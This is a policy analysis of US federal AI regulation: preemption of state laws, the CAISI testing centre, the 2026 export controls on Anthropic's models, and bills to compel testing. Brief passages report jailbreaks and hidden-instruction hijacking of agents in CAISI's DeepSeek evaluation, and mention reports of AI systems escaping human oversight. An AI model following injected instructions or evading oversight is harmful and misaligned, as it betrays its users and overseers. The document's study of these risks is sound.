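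A federal ceiling could also lock in early rules. Bullock's main fear is that Congress will pass a reasonable framework for the AI of 2026 and then fail to update it as models become more dangerous. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. Developers value a fixed rule because they can plan around it, but that rule may not suit the public if the risks change within a year or two.

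Finally, federal preemption could remove state laws and put little in their place. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that a weak federal standard works like a moratorium, because it blocks stricter state rules without doing much itself. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly criticized the White House's March proposal, saying it would replace state laws in the most important areas with "essentially nothing".

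That criticism applies to the 2025 moratorium and the White House framework. It applies less well to GAAIA or the FRONTIER Act, which would require disclosure and outside audits from the largest developers. The main risk with these bills is that preemption could begin long before the audits do.

### What companies, states and interest groups want

The largest AI developers no longer ask for a blanket ban on state laws, but they disagree about what should come first.

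In its blueprint, OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states develop matching laws and Congress then adopts them nationally. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covers those risks, but to leave states in control of matters such as child safety. In September, Lehane wrote that states should keep strengthening their standards until Congress acts. The same day, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one to set up a process for designating independent assessors.

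The blueprint does not specify when a framework counts as "in place". Compulsory federal testing would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, but OpenAI does not say whether preemption would also wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI for specifying preemption much more fully than the measurement methods and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on.

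Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) takes a stricter position. It says Congress should preempt state law only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the one the company proposes, with outside evaluators and an agency that can seek penalties. Even then, preemption should be "surgical", displacing only state rules on functions Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Under the proposal, courts would resolve unclear cases in the states' favour, and a company that followed the federal rules could still face lawsuits under state law.

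Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) says less about state law. Google wants the federal government to lead on national security and proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, modelled on bodies such as FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (December 2025) would have Congress regulate how companies develop models and states punish harmful uses. It also proposes a short disclosure rule requiring developers to state who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports and its terms of service.

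If Congress adopted a16z's plan and preempted state laws on development, developers would no longer have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which is the outcome AI Now warns about.

| Company | Preemption | Federal testing | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State laws on the same frontier risks, once a federal framework is in place | Compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, without power to block | Yearly audit, plus regular assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies |
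| Anthropic | Only after a strong federal law, and only for the functions it covers | Developers test; an agency reviews the results and may seek penalties or limits on release | Compulsory independent evaluation within six months of the law's passage |
| Google | Federal lead on national security | Industry-funded regulator sets standards; government gets early access to the most advanced models | Yearly audits, reported confidentially to the regulator |
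| a16z | Congress regulates development, states regulate harmful use | A federal technical office could test for national security risks | None proposed |

State officials mostly oppose preemption, and the opposition is not purely partisan. Broadband Breakfast reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to preemption by the FCC. Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curbing state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers in states that lead on AI legislation criticized the framework the White House published in March 2026.

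There are exceptions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing that Colorado's Democratic governor had asked Congress to preempt laws like his own state's 2024 act (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Governor Polis had worried that the act would be too complex to comply with.

Worker and consumer advocates argue that preemption would take away tools that states already use, Broadband Breakfast reported. GAAIA drew opposition from labour groups, civil society groups and industry, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Child safety advocates are among the opponents, and Bullock points out that the draft could displace state child safety laws without replacing them with federal ones.

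### What cars and medical devices suggest

Thierer told the hearing that Congress had already preempted state laws on aviation, railways, and food and drugs. In each of these industries, a federal agency regulates safety. These cases are good precedents for replacing state rules with federal ones, but not for removing state rules without replacing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, with earlier technologies, differences between state laws were rarely enough on their own to bring about preemption, and that Congress rarely took over a whole field.

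Federal law on car pollution is a compromise that lets one state go further than the federal government. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California regulated exhaust before Congress did, so it can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. The agency must grant one unless it finds one of a few faults, such as that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Other states can adopt California's standards only without changes, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

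Congress could do the same for AI by letting California set stricter rules for frontier developers and letting New York and Illinois copy them word for word. States could still experiment, and developers would not face fifty different sets of rules. But training a separate model for California is harder than building a separate car for it, so developers would often follow California's rules on model design nationwide, which the Chamber already complains about.

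A waiver also makes a state's powers depend on who is president. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. The agency withdrew a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress revoked three more, and California sued. An AI waiver would probably come from the Commerce Department, which President Trump has told to identify "onerous" state AI laws.

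For medical devices, preemption of state law can depend on how thoroughly the federal government reviewed the device. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court still let a woman sue a pacemaker's maker under state law after the device failed and she needed emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the pacemaker because it was similar to devices already on sale. That type of review took about 20 hours on average and did not establish that the device was safe.

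*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The FDA had put the catheter through its full approval process, which took an average of about 1,200 hours and required the maker to show that the device was safe and effective. The Court held eight to one that federal law barred the patient's claims. Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking the federal requirements.

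These cases are a useful guide to how much federal review would justify protection from state law. Courts would not apply them directly to AI, because the outcome depended on the wording of the device statute, and GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act would both preserve general state law. Device makers gained the most protection from state law when a federal agency had closely examined the particular product. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish documents and hire auditors, but no federal official would decide whether a model was safe. That process is closer to the pacemaker's quick clearance than to the catheter's full approval.

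To get protection like the catheter maker's, a developer would have to accept something like FDA approval before release. OpenAI's blueprint rejects such a requirement, since it would let CAISI recommend safeguards but not block a model.

### Compromises between a ban and a free hand

Suppose Congress requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and California later orders them to let outside experts test each new model for biological risks before release. Whether California can enforce that order depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses.

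Under issue-by-issue preemption, Congress displaces state law only on subjects it has addressed. Bullock favours this because Congress would not have to guess what a broad phrase like "AI development" will cover. Child safety and hiring would stay with the states. But if Congress defined the issue as "catastrophic risk", it would displace California's order even though no federal law required testing. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by defining the issues as narrow functions, so a federal rule on reporting would not displace a state rule on testing.

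Under one-for-one replacement, a federal duty would displace only state laws that impose the same duty, not every state law on the same subject. A federal duty to publish a framework would replace state duties to publish one, but California's testing order would stand until Congress required tests too. This would remove most of the duplication developers face today. States could still add new kinds of duties, so a developer worried about future state laws would gain little certainty.

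A federal floor would let California keep its testing order and require a more detailed framework than Congress does. States would lose nothing, and people in states without AI laws would gain some protection. Developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so a floor would do the least to reduce their costs. It could still help if states accepted a federal report in place of their own, as California and New York already can for incident reports.

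Hung also includes waivers and conditional preemption among the middle options. Congress could, for example, delay preemption until the federal system is working. State audit duties might stay in force until the Commerce Department had licensed enough auditors to cover every large developer. Companies would then have a reason to help the federal system start quickly, and state rules would still apply if it were delayed.

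The last compromise is a federal ceiling that expires, which would block California's testing order for a few years. GAAIA takes this approach. Unusually, its transparency and audit duties would expire along with the preemption after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Both sides would therefore lose something if Congress did nothing, because developers would face state laws again and safety advocates would lose the federal audits.

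Sunset clauses do not reliably return powers to the states. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 it blocked certain state laws on credit reporting until 2004, and it made that restriction permanent shortly before the deadline. Industries that benefit from a temporary ban have years to organise for its renewal, and by then few legislators remember what the states would have done without it.

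## What can the US government's AI evaluation centre do today?

CAISI can test any model that a developer agrees to hand over. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix problems found in testing. In June 2026 the administration also told it to stop publishing its results. The main House proposals would build federal oversight around the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, so its record is some guide to what states would get in return for giving up their own laws.

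### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Congress never passed a law setting it up, so a later administration could rename it, redirect it or close it. Closure looked possible in early 2025, when, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025), the institute was bracing for cuts by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. It seemed especially exposed because most of its staff were still on probation and so easier to dismiss. Axios credited its survival to pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise.

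In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the centre's name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security", and said the centre would help American AI advance while keeping it secure. By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

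The centre's mandate is now broader than testing American models for dangerous abilities. NIST also has it examine foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and compare American AI with that of rival countries. The centre is the industry's main contact in government. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests.

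ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, but Transformer describes CAISI's people as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In July 2026 they included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

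### How a voluntary testing agreement works

In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. xAI had an agreement with the institute by March 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls them "expanded collaborations".

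By then CAISI had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI plan, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Axios described the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

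Suppose the San Francisco company has such an agreement and has just finished training a model. It gives CAISI's testers access before the launch. It may also give them a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* lists this second kind of access among the terms of the May agreements. It matters because the ordinary version might refuse to discuss nerve agents. Testers would then learn something about the safeguards, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

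The testers then look for abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and give the company feedback. The company can fix a weakness, dispute the finding or launch the model unchanged, because no law requires developers or the government to act on CAISI's advice.

The public may learn nothing about the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about them and did not include every frontier developer. The institute chose to publish some results. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart reported on OpenAI's o1 model. In the American team's tests, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the other models tested solved 35%.

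### A published evaluation: DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows in more detail what the office can do. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them without an agreement with the company. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

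One test measured how easily a user could get around a model's safeguards. The evaluators sent plainly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to ignore its rules. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

Another test concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as handling someone's email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a message. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

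The gap is too large to be an accident of the test, but its exact size depends on the attack used. American companies had probably trained their models to resist well-known jailbreaks, and a new one might have worked better against them. The result also suited the government, and Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI has not published an equally detailed report on how the newest American models resist attack.

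### A change of director and a new order

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and replaced Burns within days. Transformer reported that the White House intervened when Burns was four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, but a Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". The department praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

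Fall resigned after a few months. CAISI has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST has filled in. A statute would not automatically have prevented this, because presidents can usually dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress creates. Congress would have to include more specific provisions, such as required qualifications or a fixed term.

The administration was meanwhile planning a larger role for the national-security agencies. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump said he did not want to endanger the country's lead over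 China.

The president signed a version of the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

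The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

The order does not mention CAISI and requires the lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, while a good test of hacking ability might use classified knowledge of how foreign governments break into networks. The order's stated purpose is to coordinate agencies on new national-security concerns, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)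 stresses stronger cyber defences and American leadership.

However, the definition of a covered model depends only on cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at virology would not be covered, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to examine it. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

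### The halt to published evaluations

About a week after the order, administration officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while agencies put the order into effect. The instruction came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

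Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explained exactly how a model had helped a tester break into a bank would help criminals. But CAISI could publish a score without the method, as it did for o1, and the instruction applied to entire reports. Some officials also thought that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

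The halt seems to have been partial. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the instruction. But members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped.

The missing reports also make it hard to judge CAISI's recent work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That could mean CAISI found little, or that no one was willing to publish what it found.

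### The 19 days when Anthropic's models were off the market

On 12 June, ten days after an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5, and on Fable 5, the version open to the public. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, which in practice took the models away from everyone until Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

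The administration was concerned that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A senior official praised Lutnick for "fixing a problem". Bullock thinks whether the decision was wise depends on how serious the vulnerability that prompted it was.

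Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations barely affected the ban, even though testing models for this kind of danger is the centre's job. It also reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier and that officials briefed Fall on its abilities. The decision came out of a contest for influence among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. Better tests would not have changed that, because no rule required anyone to consult the results.

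The legal basis was also uncertain. Export-control law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who types questions into Fable never receives the model itself, so it is doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Anthropic had no hearing before the decision, and the export-control statute exempts such decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

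On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release.

### A secret framework and a public pledge

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. In practice, this means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

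The exemption avoids burdening developers that compete with cheap Chinese open models. It is hard to defend as a security measure, because if testers later find a danger, a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one that people have already downloaded. The administration may be assuming that open models will stay less capable than closed ones.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

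After reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, President Trump hosted a White House lunch on 29 September at which leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied. By contrast, SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that departs from its own published framework.

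On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* linked it to the same meeting. The White House later said the president had formally established the force and had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

### Who CAISI's staff answer to

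On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official cited coordination problems, and a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

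Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. That is plausible, since in June people with access to the president, not CAISI's experts, made the decisions.

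CAISI was never legally independent. It is part of a department whose secretary, Lutnick, serves at the president's pleasure, so the White House could already have asked him to suppress a finding. The new arrangement removes the people between the White House and the testers, and puts the testers under Cairncross, who helped to stop the public reports. No one has produced evidence that the White House changed a result, but while the reports stay private, outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it did.

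### Is this licensing without a licensing law?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president in effect sets the standard a model must meet and decides who may use it early and when the public gets it. This licensing system developed step by step. The ban on Fable showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and OpenAI then agreed to a "voluntary" delay.

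*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion in June, calling the testing programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use new models early. Until then, developers had made that choice themselves.

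The administration denies that its review amounts to licensing. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, and the June order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. The review also differs from a real licence in its legal force. Practising medicine without a licence is illegal, but a developer that skipped the government's review would have broken no rule.

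That difference is real, but it probably does little to reassure the three companies. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. The evidence for Conner's view is still only one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, both within a month. These cases show that the government can get its way with the largest developers, but not that every new model needs permission. The framework's exemption for open models suggests that many do not.

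The framework's secrecy is a stronger ground for complaint than the word "licensing". In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer refused a licence under an ordinary statute can read the standard, demand reasons and go to court. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. The worry is that the present arrangement would let a president favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one without anyone being able to prove it.

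The administration used an export-control power against a single company rather than announcing a mandatory permit system. It lifted the controls within three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute, and they might. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would get access through back channels, case by case. They also admitted that a secret NSA benchmark would let officials pick winners.

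### What the government can already compel

Other parts of the federal government can force AI companies to hand over information. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, so it could in principle act against a company that ignored the September accord, if the company's promise in it was specific enough.

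The FTC has a separate power to order companies to file reports, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking any law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that Congress has to renew periodically, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. While the act is in force, a president could try the same approach again without a new AI law from Congress.

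These powers mostly let the government obtain information that a company already has. An FTC investigator could demand the results if the San Francisco company had tested whether its model could help someone with biological weapons, but a subpoena would not make the company run a good test if it had never done so. Export controls can take a model off the market, but they do not require anyone to test it first.

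## Should a government evaluation body be able to compel tests and block releases?

CAISI has neither the power to make a company submit its model for testing nor the separate power to stop the model's release. The case for compulsory testing of the most capable models is strong, because under a voluntary system the company decides whether its model is tested. The case for a power to block releases is weaker, mainly because today's tests are too unreliable to determine which models may be released. It is most convincing for short emergency orders that a court can review.

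### From voluntary tests to stop orders

Congress could start by writing CAISI into law, so that a Commerce Secretary could no longer close it at will. Senator Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act would do this and have the centre write voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The House Science Committee unanimously approved a similar bill, Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

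The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text posted for that vote, would let CAISI sign voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified tests. The director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". CAISI could not publish information from a company without that company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. If a company gave CAISI records showing that it had ignored its own safety framework, California probably could not use them to enforce SB 53.

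The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, and expires after five years. It lets CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte called the money "insufficient" and proposed amendments for $100 million and no cap on experts, but withdrew both. Transformer reports that a House rule kept the bill from authorising more than $20 million.

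GAAIA, the June discussion draft, would go further and turn CAISI into a regulator. Section 102 would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorise $100 million a year. CAISI's security guidelines would stay voluntary, according to Rep. Trahan's office, but other sections would let it write binding rules on what developers publish and how licensed auditors assess them.

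CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found no clear duty to act on the auditor's recommendations. A company could therefore pay for an audit that finds serious problems, submit it on time and leave those problems unfixed.

Neither bill guarantees that the government sees a model before the public does, but Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register each frontier model and give the NSA its weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available. An AI Safety Board bill would have guaranteed 45 days of access, but opponents blocked it in September.

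Warner's bill also defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by the computing power used to train it. The U.S. Senate (2026) text covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This would cover small but dangerous models that fall below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it.

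In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST set safety standards for frontier models and that government and private testers check the models against them continuously, not just before release. An aide told Roll Call that government experts might test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might check whether AI agents deceive their operators. Her framework goes further than guaranteed access because companies would have to meet a standard as well as hand over a model. Cantwell has not decided how to enforce the standards, so the framework may or may not include a power to block releases.

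The FRONTIER Act, which the same House sponsors introduced in July, provides for audits and a stop power. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor to report at least every six months on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations. The Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident.

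As introduced, the bill does not require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's revisions of 19 November address this gap by letting the government order the company to correct a fault. Such an order suits many problems better than a ban. If an auditor found that too many employees could copy a model's weights, the government could order the company to restrict access to the weights while customers kept using the model.

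Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release, development or use inside the company after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition covers the timing of the risk but not of the catastrophe itself, so a model that creates a small but real chance of a catastrophe next year might qualify today. By default, the suspension order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

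Several other proposals include a power to stop a model:

- The Senate draft under discussion in September would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters and noted that negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests.
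- Representative Ted Lieu's July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- The SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in outline in November, includes an emergency authority.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar a developer from releasing an advanced AI system without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine at $1 million a day or more. But the bill sets no score that a system must reach, so it would not block a dangerous model whose developer had taken part in the testing.

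Its tests would also cover many kinds of risk. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes a sponsor who wants a federal body to look for threats to jobs and civil liberties as well as infrastructure. The Energy Department has deep expertise in nuclear weapons but no special skill in predicting unemployment. Senator Blackburn's broader draft contains a similar programme, and the U.S. Senate text lists an "obligation to participate".

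| Proposal | What it compels | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nothing | None |
| GAAIA | Publication and audits | Penalties for not hiring an auditor or withholding records |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Model weights to the NSA 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |
| Cantwell's framework | Continuous tests and audits against NIST standards | Undecided |
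| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Audits at least every six months for the largest developers | Stop order, with up to $10 million a day and prison for defying it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department tests | No release without taking part; at least $1 million a day |
| Senate draft (September) | Design to prevent catastrophic risks | Government can block a release |

### One release under three laws

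Suppose the San Francisco company plans to release a model on 1 June. On 25 May, testers get around its safeguards and find that the model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus.

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, CAISI can test the model only if the company agrees. It tells the company the result, and the director can also send an assessment directly to the National Security Council. The company can postpone the launch, add a filter or release the model unchanged on 1 June. If it had refused the test, it could have launched on the same day without learning of the problem. The president could still use export controls, as in June 2026, because the bill does not limit them.

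Under Warner's bill, the company has to give the NSA the weights by 11 May, so NSA engineers can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards without relying on the company for access. They find the danger a week before the planned launch on 1 June. But PolicyRisk describes fines for withholding a model and no order against releasing a dangerous one, so the company could probably still launch on that date.

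If the company refused to hand over the weights and launched anyway, it would owe at least $9 million by the end of August. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than a day. The minimum fine would therefore do little to deter the largest developers, though a court could impose a higher one.

The FRONTIER Act is slower but much more forceful. Suppose the company's own licensed auditor makes the discovery, and both the government and the company then act quickly.

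| Date | What happens under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| 25 May | The auditor decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 28 May | Last day for the auditor to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary |
| 29 May | The Secretary serves a provisional order against the release, and the company applies for a hearing |
| 1 June | The company has to call off its launch |
| 28 June | Deadline for a decision after the hearing; the Secretary upholds the order and makes it final |
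| 29 June | The company sues in the federal district court in Washington, which has 10 days to set a schedule |
| 26 September | The final order expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

Before issuing the provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. At the hearing, the government would have to show its evidence and justify the order. If the Secretary did not issue a final order within a week of the decision, the provisional one would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

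The company could also end the ban by fixing the model. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. If the company applied on 10 June with evidence that a new filter worked, the Secretary would have until 24 June to answer.

Defying the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Refusing the auditor access would cost up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to force the company to comply.

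However, the bill does not require the Secretary to act on the auditor's referral. If the Secretary ignored it, the company could launch on 1 June.

The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic without a hearing. It makes section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government used any other method. But an administration could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. The bill sets the same high thresholds for a catastrophic risk as the state laws do, so an official could still use export controls by saying that a model posed a national security threat below those thresholds.

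### Would compulsion produce better testing?

A company can withdraw from voluntary testing when it expects a bad result. It can also give testers less time, or a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They pointed to AI models that had escaped human oversight, and complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents involving unreleased models.

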